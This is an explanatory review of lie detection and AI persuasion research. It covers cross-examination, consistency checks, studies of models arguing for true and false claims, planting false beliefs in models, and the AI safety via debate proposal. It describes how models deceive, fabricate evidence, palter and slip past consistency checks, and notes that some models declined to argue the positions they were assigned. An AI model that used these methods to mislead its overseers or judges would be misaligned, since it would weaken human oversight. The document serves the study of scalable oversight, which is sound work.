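Human interviewers can look for signs other than speed. *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020) found an average accuracy of 60% for methods like Vrij's, or 55% after correcting for publication bias. Observers who knew which signs to look for reached 76%, and the others 52%. The studies it reviewed varied a lot, and few tested liars who knew the method and tried to beat it.

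Checking what people say against evidence seems to work better than watching how they say it. Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) describes research by Timothy Levine in which expert questioning raised accuracy to as much as 77%. Accuracy reached 85% when interviewers held back some evidence to see whether the suspect would contradict it. This method depends on how often the liar's answers conflict with something the judge knows, whether or not the liar shows any strain.

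### How many questions expose a lie

Suppose a share *f* of the answers a liar would give to related questions conflict with known facts. If the judge asks *m* independent questions and notices every conflict, the chance of exposing the lie is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ

| Answers that conflict with known facts | Exposed by 20 questions | Exposed by 100 questions | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
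| **5%** | 64% | 99% | 59 |
| **1%** | 18% | 63% | 299 |
| **0.1%** | 2% | 10% | 2,995 |

A more capable liar lowers *f*, which the judge can offset by raising *m*. If the liar's answers conflict with the facts a fifth as often, the judge needs to ask about five times as many questions.

Judges also miss conflicts. If a judge recognises only one in five, a liar whose answers conflict with the facts 5% of the time is as safe as one whose answers conflict 1% of the time facing a judge who catches every conflict. As the capability gap grows, the liar can make fewer slips and the judge can recognise a smaller share of them. Extra questions also have to be independent to increase the liar's risk. A liar who has rehearsed the dinner can answer ten questions about the food as safely as one, so it helps to ask about something unexpected.

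Honest people also get facts wrong, because they misremember. Suppose 1% of an honest speaker's answers conflict with the facts, compared with 5% of a liar's. A judge who asks 100 questions and rejects anyone with a single conflict will reject 99% of liars but also 63% of honest speakers. If the judge rejects only those with three or more conflicts, she will reject 88% of liars and 8% of honest speakers. But if a liar matches the honest speaker's 1% rate, the judge can't tell them apart by counting conflicts, no matter how many questions she asks.

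### Which costs apply to AI systems

An AI system can avoid some of these difficulties. It can reread the conversation before each answer, so it doesn't have to remember what it invented. It can also compare each new answer with the earlier ones. Two hundred answers form 19,900 pairs, too many for a person to check during an interview but not for a computer.

A model may not show strain when it lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that interrogation works on people partly because lying tends to stress them, and leaves open whether models have any equally consistent reaction. One of its examples is a model that is just an enormous table of stored responses, where looking up a lie takes no more work than looking up a truth.

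Current models seem to reason longer when told to lie. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who doesn't care what is true. They counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) that each model wrote while reasoning. Truthful answers took 10% fewer tokens than lies in Google's Gemma, 51% fewer in OpenAI's GPT-OSS and 68% fewer in Alibaba's Qwen, which means Qwen used about three times as many tokens to lie as to tell the truth.

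Some of the extra reasoning resembled what psychologists describe in people. The models often worked out the right answer, ruled it out, and then chose among the wrong ones. But holding back the truth can't fully explain the extra reasoning, because models playing someone indifferent to the truth used about as many tokens as the liars, or more. Morales and colleagues had expected them to use the fewest. The models may simply have needed more reasoning to work out what an unusual role required. Tripling a short chain of reasoning takes very little money or time, so it is unlikely to prevent optimization from producing lies when lying is rewarded more.

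People can't easily tell when an AI system is lying either. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two copies of GPT-4.1 about a fictional crime. One copy was instructed to tell the truth, and the other was allowed to lie. Players could ask each copy up to four questions. They identified the liar in 56.6% of 415 games, and those who used all eight questions did no better. Extra questions help only when players can check the answers, and a fictional case gives them little to check against.

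The liar gave slightly shorter answers, hedged more, and asked the player three times as many questions as the truthful copy did. A simple statistical model using these signs picked out the liar 75.6% of the time. As with the human interviews, a judge who knew what to look for could have used them. However, hedging and answering with a question are habits that a generator trained to be believed could probably lose.

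A judge with access to a model's internal activity can also look there for signs of lying. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked models whether they had lied in their last message, and trained a program to detect lies from the models' internal activity as they answered yes or no. The program's accuracy, averaged over lies and honest answers, had a median of 82% across models. This method can work without a confession, but only if the model's internal activity differs when it lies.

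### Arguing against one's own opinion

If lying is difficult for models, they should argue less well for positions they reject. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. They asked four models for their views on each question several times, in different words, and kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently. The models then argued both sides in debates judged by a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

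All four models persuaded the judge more often when they defended their own view, and this was also true when they were lone advisers. But when GPT-5 compared arguments that a model had written for and against its own view, it rated the ones against that view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to offer more evidence.

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, which look better. They are unsure whether this explanation, which comes from research on people, applies to models. A simpler explanation for their results may be that the judge already agreed with many of the debaters' opinions. The judge chose the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, whoever was arguing. If it shared many of the debaters' opinions, they would win more often when defending their own views, even if they argued no better.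 The quality ratings would then be a better guide than win rates to how well the models argued, and there is no sign in those ratings that arguing against an opinion made the arguments worse. It is also unclear how far the results apply to factual lies, since the questions had no correct answers.

### Cross-examining a model

Cross-examination can be automated. The program in *Cross-Examiner* (2025) takes a model's answer and its explanation, extracts the separate claims, and writes yes-or-no questions whose answers should follow from them. If the explanation is that a whale isn't a fish because it is a mammal, one question might be whether whales produce milk. The program then compares the model's reply with the expected one. Because these questions take little effort to produce, a judge can ask many more than a human interviewer could.

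Lies have often failed such tests. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) reports experiments on older models in which about 47% to 88% of follow-up lies were consistent with the first lie, depending on the model.

A judge can also ask the same question again in different words. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty meant a loss, such as missing a pay rise by admitting that a colleague did the work. When they rephrased a dilemma or had the model answer again, recommendations to deceive changed far more often than recommendations to be honest. They argue that deception occupies smaller, less stable regions of a model's internal states. Part of the difference might arise only because the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and a rare answer is less likely to come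 up twice. The models were also only recommending deception, and a model with a reason to maintain its own lie might change its answer less often.

Consistency checks are attractive because they don't require the judge to know the right answer. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, the judge can tell that at least one of those numbers is wrong, even if the outcome won't be known for years. But a forecast can pass the check and still be wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) cites a study that found little or no correlation between how consistently models answered rephrased questions and how accurate they were. If developers trained a generator to pass these checks, it could learn to produce falsehoods that are consistent with each other.

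### Misleading without the cost of lying

A speaker can avoid inventing anything by paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true. Suppose an applicant who failed his final exams says, "I studied law in Bologna for four years." The university's records and his old classmates will confirm this, so *f* is zero, and checking more of his statements only makes him look more trustworthy. He risks exposure only if the interviewer asks whether he graduated, so asking the right question matters more than asking many. Paltering also requires suitable truths, which aren't available for every falsehood.

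Vague answers also reduce the risk by giving the judge less to check. If 5% of a liar's answers would conflict with the facts, making only five of 20 answers specific enough to check cuts the chance of exposure from 64% to 23%. People seem to lie this way. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), a meta-analysis, found that truth-tellers give more checkable details than liars, with a standardised difference of 0.49. With bell-shaped data, a random truth-teller would give more of these details than a random liar about 64% of the time. The difference was smaller when people had an incentive to appear credible.

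A judge can refuse to believe anyone who doesn't give details, just as Milgrom and Roberts's sceptical buyer treats silence as an admission. This discourages vagueness, but it also penalises honest speakers who don't know the details or can't prove them.

A generator that believes a falsehood avoids the extra work of lying. It doesn't have to hold back the truth or invent a story, because it answers related questions from what it believes. *Rift* (2026) found signs of this difference inside two small, old models. A measure of conflict in their internal activity was more than twice as high when they gave a wrong answer deceptively as when they gave the same answer naively.

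Researchers can create such beliefs deliberately. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on tens of thousands of invented documents that treated a falsehood as true. One falsehood was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Models trained this way relied on their false beliefs in practical tasks, such as writing software for an oven. They mostly kept the beliefs even when warned that their training had included something false and told to reason from first principles. The beliefs also mostly survived four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions. When the researchers instead put a falsehood in a model's instructions, the model used it in similar tasks but often abandoned it when challenged.

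Falsehoods that clashed with basic knowledge held up less well. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text. So even a sincere believer can fail a cross-examination if the false belief conflicts with enough of what they know.

Training a new model for each falsehood takes work. To avoid this, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) trained one small model to treat whatever appeared in a marked part of its instructions as fact. After training on 10,000 such "facts", the model acted on new ones as if they were its own knowledge 86% of the time on simple questions, compared with 9% before. Its internal activity showed little sign that it represented them as false. Under pressure, it abandoned them more easily than models trained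 on a single falsehood abandoned theirs.

These researchers set out to implant beliefs, and nobody has shown that training for a judge's approval also implants them. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a model rewarded for a wrong answer mostly memorised it for that one question. A judge could catch such a falsehood by asking a closely related question.

Models also repeat mistakes that nobody planted. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question 15 more times and looked for wrong answers that never changed. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between attempts, but just as many unchanging errors, or slightly more. A method that looks for disagreement between a model's answers detected the varying errors well, but on the unchanging ones it was roughly as good as guessing, and sometimes worse.

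Asking a different model helped more. One model always gave the same wrong answer to some questions, and a larger model from another company consistently repeated that answer on only 9.6% of them. This is more encouraging than the finding that nine judge models were worth about two independent votes, perhaps because answering a question separately is different from judging someone else's answer. When a speaker is sincerely wrong, a judge needs evidence from another source, as Levine's interviewers did.

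## Persuasion experiments that compare true and false claims

A judge who can't tell whether a speaker is lying has to rely on the speaker's argument. To test whether this favours the truth, researchers have the same persuader argue for both true and false claims. Participants first rate their confidence that a claim is true, usually from 0 to 100. They then discuss it with a person or model instructed to argue one side, and rate their confidence again. The truth has an advantage if beliefs move further, or more people change their answer, when the persuader's side is true.

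### What a fair comparison holds constant

The persuader has to argue equally hard for true and false claims. If a model refuses to argue for a falsehood, or gives up halfway, truth will seem to have an advantage even if listeners can't tell the difference. The persuader's record also matters, because people who have just seen it proved right will trust it more on the next question. Participants need to start with as much room to move towards the truth as towards the falsehood.

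In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-option quiz questions while a persuader tried to steer them over a chat. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money by succeeding. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers chose Claude's assigned answer 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong.

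People who took the quiz alone already got 70% of the answers right, so that result may overstate the advantage of arguing for the truth. In a separate analysis, Liu and colleagues measured accuracy against that of people who took the quiz alone. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for falsehoods. Human persuaders raised or lowered it by 7.8 points.

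By this measure, false arguments were slightly more effective than true ones, but they also had more room to change the result. Starting from 70%, true arguments could add at most 30 points, while false ones could take away 70. Claude achieved about 41% of the possible gain and 22% of the possible loss, so true arguments were again more effective relative to what was possible. None of the three measures is clearly the right one, since people who already know an answer may be harder to persuade than people who don't. Liu and colleagues suggest using questions that about half of people get right.

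### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided this problem by choosing undecided people. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and took part only if they rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, typically for five to ten minutes. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant promoting a falsehood.

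The first three studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first used a version retrained to remove its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both studies, the model was allowed to invent evidence. In the third, the standard version was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Model | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims (for / against) |
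|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o without safeguards** | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| **Standard GPT-4o** | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| **GPT-4o told to be accurate** | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

When the model could lie, it was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. The uncertainty ranges allow for an average truth advantage of up to about 1 point in the first study and 3.6 in the second. In both studies, people who heard the case for a theory rated the arguments more highly than people who heard the case against it.

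Arguing for the truth did produce more large changes in belief. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promotion tended to persuade many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to give it up almost entirely. These large shifts may matter more than the average shift for a judge who accepts a claim only when nearly certain.

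False beliefs were also easy to undo. After the researchers told participants that the model had probably misled them, a model rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. In the fourth study, people who had heard the case against a theory also had a corrective conversation, and it left their new beliefs in place. But the correcting model had the full transcript and instructions to identify falsehoods, and the researchers did not test a dishonest corrector.

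The instruction to be accurate created a truth advantage, but part of it came from the model failing to promote theories as instructed. In 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory using only accurate claims, it made no real case for the theory and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, promotion raised belief by roughly 7.6 points, about 64% of its effect in the second study. The model's failure to argue its side therefore accounts for about two fifths of the drop in promotion's average effect, from 11.9 points to 4.6. When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations in which the model would have complied, debunking changed belief by 3.1 points more than promotion did, with an uncertainty range that almost reached zero.

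The fourth study used four models that were among the strongest at the time, with their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence. Three of them mostly did as instructed:

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | False claims when told to promote | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 97% | 41% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| **Grok 4** | 94% | 82% | +20.9 | −18.5 |
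| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 88% | 89% | +16.1 | −25.3 |

GPT-5.2 argued for the theory only 21% of the time. It more often argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A developer can therefore train a model so that users hear better arguments for the truth, but users lose this advantage when they talk to a different model. Among the three compliant models, the one that lied least promoted the theory most successfully, so inventing more evidence doesn't seem to have helped much.

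The same study asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they were to share it. Debunking clearly affected these answers more than promotion did. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22. Promotion by Claude, Grok or Gemini raised the share who would publish a supporting post by only 4 to 9 points, although it moved private belief about as much as debunking did. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. If that's right, a judge who has to defend a verdict publicly might also be harder to fool, but these posts were hypothetical and nobody had to defend them.

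Conspiracy theories may also be unusually hard to argue against, because participants chose ones they had already heard of and half believed. Most false claims never become that familiar or believable.

### Misleading people with accurate claims

GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories when only 5.9% of the claims it made for them were false. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. The model could pick out suspicious facts, leave out the context that explained them, or pair two true statements to imply a false conclusion. The lone seller in Milgrom and Roberts's model could mislead an unsophisticated buyer in the same way.

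Even when allowed to lie, GPT-4o mostly used accurate claims to promote the theories. Costello and colleagues found that the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest average accuracy raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three studies, about as much as promoting conversations did overall. This is weaker evidence than the effect of the instruction, because the model may have made more accurate claims when the theory itself was more plausible.

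Persuaders who are free to lie rarely rely on paltering alone. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, analysed 3,563 conversations in which models or people argued for answers the researchers had assigned. Only 51 contained misleading statements without any false ones. When models argued for a wrong answer, 94% of the conversations contained a false statement and 68% a misleading one. Paltering alone may therefore become common only when something, such as a fact-checker, discourages outright lying. Paltering is also harder to detect. The researchers who labelled a sample of these conversations by hand agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other feature.

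Checking each claim separately won't catch a model that misleads people with true statements. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) discuss a proposal to cross-examine the model about the overall impression it has given. The listener could ask, for instance, whether a day of independent research would change their mind. Such a model must then admit that it misled them or lie. This helps only if the model has to answer truthfully, as GPT-4o was told to do, or if somebody can check its answer later.

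### Persuading with many claims

Models seem to persuade mainly by presenting facts, or things that sound like facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a model argue against conspiracy theories under different restrictions. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the model presented relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade, but by only 3.8 points when it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Persuading through facts would favour the truth if listeners could tell real facts from invented ones.

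Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied how efforts to make models more persuasive affect their accuracy. In their experiments, 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The positions at issue were matters of opinion, so the experiments can't directly measure whether it is easier to persuade people of something true than something false, but the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made.

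In one method, the persuader generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one that a reward model predicted would change the listener's mind the most. For open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive on average than models given a basic instruction to persuade, but for one version of GPT-4o the share of accurate claims was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer of two GPT-4o versions was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

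The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. But across all the experiments, inaccurate claims added no persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Models seem to persuade by making many claims, and to make more mistakes when they make more claims. Training models to imitate conversations that had persuaded people made them more accurate but not noticeably more persuasive, so training on persuasion doesn't always reduce accuracy.

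If this is right, an optimizer can come to make more false claims even when they persuade no better than true ones. This can happen if adding another claim helps persuade the judge and inventing one takes less effort than finding a true one.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that quantity matters. It compared models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. The gap narrowed but did not close after the debaters had another eight hours to study and practise against the AI.

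The models wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost immediately. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups and models, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

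Listeners barely noticed the inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that it had lied or made things up. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the models' persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is of little help to a judge who gives a verdict straight after the conversation.

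### Questions with known answers

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments using questions with a right and a wrong answer, mostly about physics, probability and logic, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than a model of the Earth the same size. Participants answered 30 questions and rated their confidence, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. To compare true and false claims, the researchers looked at conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant's first answer, and counted the adviser as successful if the participant switched. Advisers defending the right answer and advisers defending the wrong one therefore both started with a participant who disagreed.

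In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. For the last question, the adviser was equally likely to be arguing for the truth or a falsehood, and participants were on average 90% confident in their original answer. The advisers succeeded this often:

| Adviser | Arguing for the truth | Arguing for a falsehood | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Another participant** | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
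| **GPT-5** | 78% | 63% | 15 points |

The truth advantage for human advisers is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5's is marginally significant (*p* = 0.06), and the two advantages don't differ significantly. GPT-5 was clearly more persuasive overall, succeeding in 83% of conversations compared with 65% for human advisers.

If the pattern in the table is real, it supports the pessimists. Falsehoods succeeded nearly twice as often with GPT-5 as with a human adviser (63% versus 33%), while truths succeeded only a fifth more often (78% versus 65%). At these rates, for most accepted answers to be right, a human adviser has to be right at least 34% of the time and GPT-5 about 45% of the time. But the experiment had only 263 participants, too few to show that more persuasive advisers reduce the advantage of truths over falsehoods.

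The truth advantage depended heavily on how confident participants were. In the first two experiments, the last question was one they had felt unsure about, and there was no truth advantage. In the first experiment, models succeeded with 76% of true answers and 82% of false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Combining the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a model's truth advantage is about 1 point when the listener is 50% confident and 17 points when 90% confident.

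Nearly all of that change came from participants who had started with the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated success of false arguments fell from 82% to 60%. Participants who had started with the wrong answer were almost as willing to accept the truth when they were confident as when they were unsure. This suggests that the confident people who were right often knew something that helped them see through a bad argument. Confidence alone was a poor sign of knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

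In the third experiment, conversation seemed to make both true and false answers more persuasive, but it helped the true ones much more. Some participants saw only a message stating which answer was correct, with no reasons. Over the first four questions, among participants who didn't learn the right answers afterwards, these messages succeeded 25% of the time when true and 32% when false. Full conversations succeeded 81% of the time for true answers and 48% for false ones. The adviser's record could have influenced these figures, because each adviser was either right on all four questions or wrong on all four.

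Some falsehoods were hard to defend. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and models that had to argue for day 5 gave up 54% of the time. Across all the experiments, models gave up in 8% of conversations in which they argued for a falsehood, but in only one of 1,467 in which they argued for the truth. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, while the older GPT-4.5 sometimes did. A better persuader may thus remove part of the truth's advantage by continuing to argue for the falsehood as instructed.

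### Knowing that the answer is false

Jones and colleagues could also compare people who argued for their own original answer with people who argued against it. Overall, the two groups did about equally well, at 50% and 48%. But the truth advantage was much larger when people argued against their own answer:

| Human adviser | Arguing for the truth | Arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| **Defends own original answer** | 56% | 43% |
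| **Argues against own original answer** | 74% | 26% |

Advisers had the least success when arguing for falsehoods they had originally rejected. This fits the idea that lying takes effort, but another possible explanation is that these questions were easier. The adviser always argued against the participant's first answer, so in these cases both people had first answered correctly.

There is no equivalent comparison for the models, because the right answer was usually also the one they would have given without instructions. Their advantage when arguing for the truth might therefore come from arguing for their own answer. A model that had learned a falsehood in training might argue for it as well as it now argues for the truth.

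### When nobody reveals the right answer

In the third experiment, the final conversation was about the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Before that, the adviser had been either right or wrong four times in a row. Only some participants had learned the right answer after each conversation. The adviser then changed this many minds:

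| Adviser's record | Participants had learned the answers | Participants had not |
|---|---|---|
| **Right four times** | 67% | 38% |
| **Wrong four times** | 21% | 48% |

Participants who knew an adviser's track record took it into account. Those who didn't know it were at least as willing to follow the adviser that had always been wrong as the other adviser (48% versus 38%), though the difference could be chance. They had rejected many of its earlier falsehoods, but this didn't make them trust it less on the next question. When participants were unsure of their answer, as in the first experiment, an adviser they had seen proved wrong four times still persuaded 61% of them to change it.

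Participants in Liu and colleagues' quiz were more cautious. After staying at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Unlike the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments, they earned money for correct answers, and this may have made them more suspicious. Even so, a judge who rewards answers that nobody can check will usually know no more about the adviser's record than the people who never learned it.

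### From hurried laypeople to expert overseers

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public who heard a single adviser for a few minutes. Conversations in Jones and colleagues' first experiment averaged 1.2 minutes. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues let participants look up the answers. The results therefore apply most directly to consultancy with a hurried judge. Someone overseeing an AI system's research could run its code, read its sources and spend days on a verdict.

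It is unclear how much expertise would help. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject gave more accurate answers at first but were no harder to mislead. However, only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about specialists. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted persuasion better. The benefit of well-founded confidence suggests that experts would have an advantage on questions within their knowledge, but perhaps not on the questions where developers most need help.

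The persuaders were limited too. Most were told to persuade but got no feedback on what had worked. The exceptions were the coached debaters, who could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and the models in the 2025 study that imitated successful conversations or used a reward model to choose replies. Even in that study, no model went through repeated rounds of trying arguments and being rewarded for those that worked, as a generator trained against a judge would.

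Access to evidence probably helps a judge more than general knowledge does. Hou, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation*, had GPT-4 advise other models on questions about a text. Deceptive advice reduced the judges' accuracy by up to 23% compared with truthful advice, but showing them more of the text offset part of the harm. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gave human judges quotations of the relevant evidence, with an explanation of how it supported an AI system's verdict. People didn't follow wrong advice more often with these explanations than with no explanation. The researchers warn that a system could still choose its quotations selectively, and a judge who sees only the quotations can't know what it left out.

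## The claim that a lie is harder to defend than to refute

A second adviser who has read the same text could point out what the first one's quotations leave out. Irving and colleagues built their 2018 debate proposal on this idea. Two equally capable AI systems debate, and a person decides which of them told the most useful truths. The proposal's central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

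If a lie is harder to defend than to refute, a system that gives a false answer in a debate will usually lose to a copy of itself, so training should teach it to give true answers. Neither debater has to lie, because they choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues didn't think theory alone could establish the claim, and wrote that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

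### From a holiday to a passport

Their example is a debate between two systems, Alice and Bob, about where someone should go on holiday:

1. Alice says Alaska. The judge can't tell whether one of the thousands of other places would be better.
2. Bob says Bali. The judge now has only two places to compare, and Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead.
3. Alice says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. If she is right, the beaches don't matter, so the dispute is now about one document.
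4. Bob says that the express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge can look this up and compare it with the date of the trip.

The debate ends when one side can say nothing more that could change the judge's mind, which may be long after the judge feels sure. This judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first move and then sure of Alaska after Alice's reply, and at least one of those judgments would have been wrong.

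Alice and Bob never discuss Alaska's summers or Bali's beaches. If Alice had dropped the passport argument and suggested Hawaii instead, she should have lost, because she would have left Bob's answer to Alaska unchallenged. This rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument. It also makes lying risky, since one exposed flaw is enough to lose, however good the liar's other points were.

### Why the honest side always has a winning reply

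Suppose Alice defends a claim with one of two arguments, Bob raises one of two objections, and Alice gives one of two answers. The debate can end in eight ways, and the judge would rule on them like this:

| Alice's argument | Bob's objection | Her first possible answer | Her second possible answer | Winner if she picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | A1 | Convinces the judge | Fails | Alice |
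| **A** | A2 | Fails | Fails | Bob |
| **B** | B1 | Fails | Convinces the judge | Alice |
| **B** | B2 | Convinces the judge | Fails | Alice |

Alice should open with argument B, because she has a good answer to both objections to it. If she opened with argument A, Bob could win by raising objection A2. If she had no good answer to B2 either, Bob could win whichever argument she chose.

In any game like this, one side can force a win. That side always has at least one move that keeps the win, and no move by the other side can take it away. If the judge's verdicts on the endings are correct, the side that can force a win is telling the truth. The judge hears only one debate, whether there are eight possible debates, as here, or ten billion, as there would be with ten choices at each of ten moves.

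Irving and colleagues used this idea to work out how much an opponent adds. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With one adviser, such a judge can settle problems in NP. For example, an adviser can give the judge a timetable to check as proof that a school can schedule its classes without clashes. But an adviser usually can't give a short proof that a player has a winning strategy in a board game, because that depends on every reply the other player could make.

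If two debaters play perfectly and the number of moves grows polynomially with the size of the problem, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and is thought to include much harder problems, such as perfect play in many board games.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can check a long calculation. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven:

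1. She has to give a count for each half of the range. She says four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second count.
2. She says two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the first count.
3. She says one from 9 to 10 and one from 11 to 12. Bob challenges the first count again.
4. She says that 9 is prime and 10 isn't. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses.

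Her counts must add up to the false total, so at least one of them is false at every step. If she had said six and given the true counts, Bob would have had no false count to challenge. Doubling the range adds only one step, so about 20 steps are enough for the first million numbers.

### Early tests with images

In 2018 language models were too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. Before each move, a search program tried out 10,000 continuations of the game to decide which pixel to reveal. The honest player won this often, on average:

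| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins if the liar needn't name a digit | Honest player wins if the liar must name one first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| **6** | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a digit accounted for most of the improvement with four pixels and about half of it with six. A liar who doesn't have to commit can switch to whichever false digit fits the revealed pixels.

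The lies that still worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit, so an honest player couldn't point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. Even a simple lie may therefore work if the rules don't let the opponent show the evidence against it.

Irving and colleagues also built a game in which two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If the honest player says a certain spot is the cat's green eye, the liar might say it is a blade of grass. The honest player can reply that grass would continue above or below the spot, and the argument continues until the players disagree about a single pixel. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in informal games, but they ran no formal experiment.

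### What the proof takes for granted

The PSPACE result supports the central claim only if four things are true of a real debate:

- Both debaters can find their best moves.
- They are equally able.
- A short line of argument leads to something the judge can check.
- The judge rules correctly on it.

The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters don't, and the honest one may need far more than the liar. Bob can't refute a false count of the primes below some enormous number unless he knows which half is wrong, and he may have no practical way to find out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original design may require the honest side to simulate an exponential number of steps. They give new rules under which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even if the liar uses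 exponentially many.

Their rules also cover random processes, which Irving and colleagues had left as an open problem. If Alice claims to have simulated 100 coin tosses and reports heads every time, Bob can't call any single toss impossible, even though the chance of the whole sequence is only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

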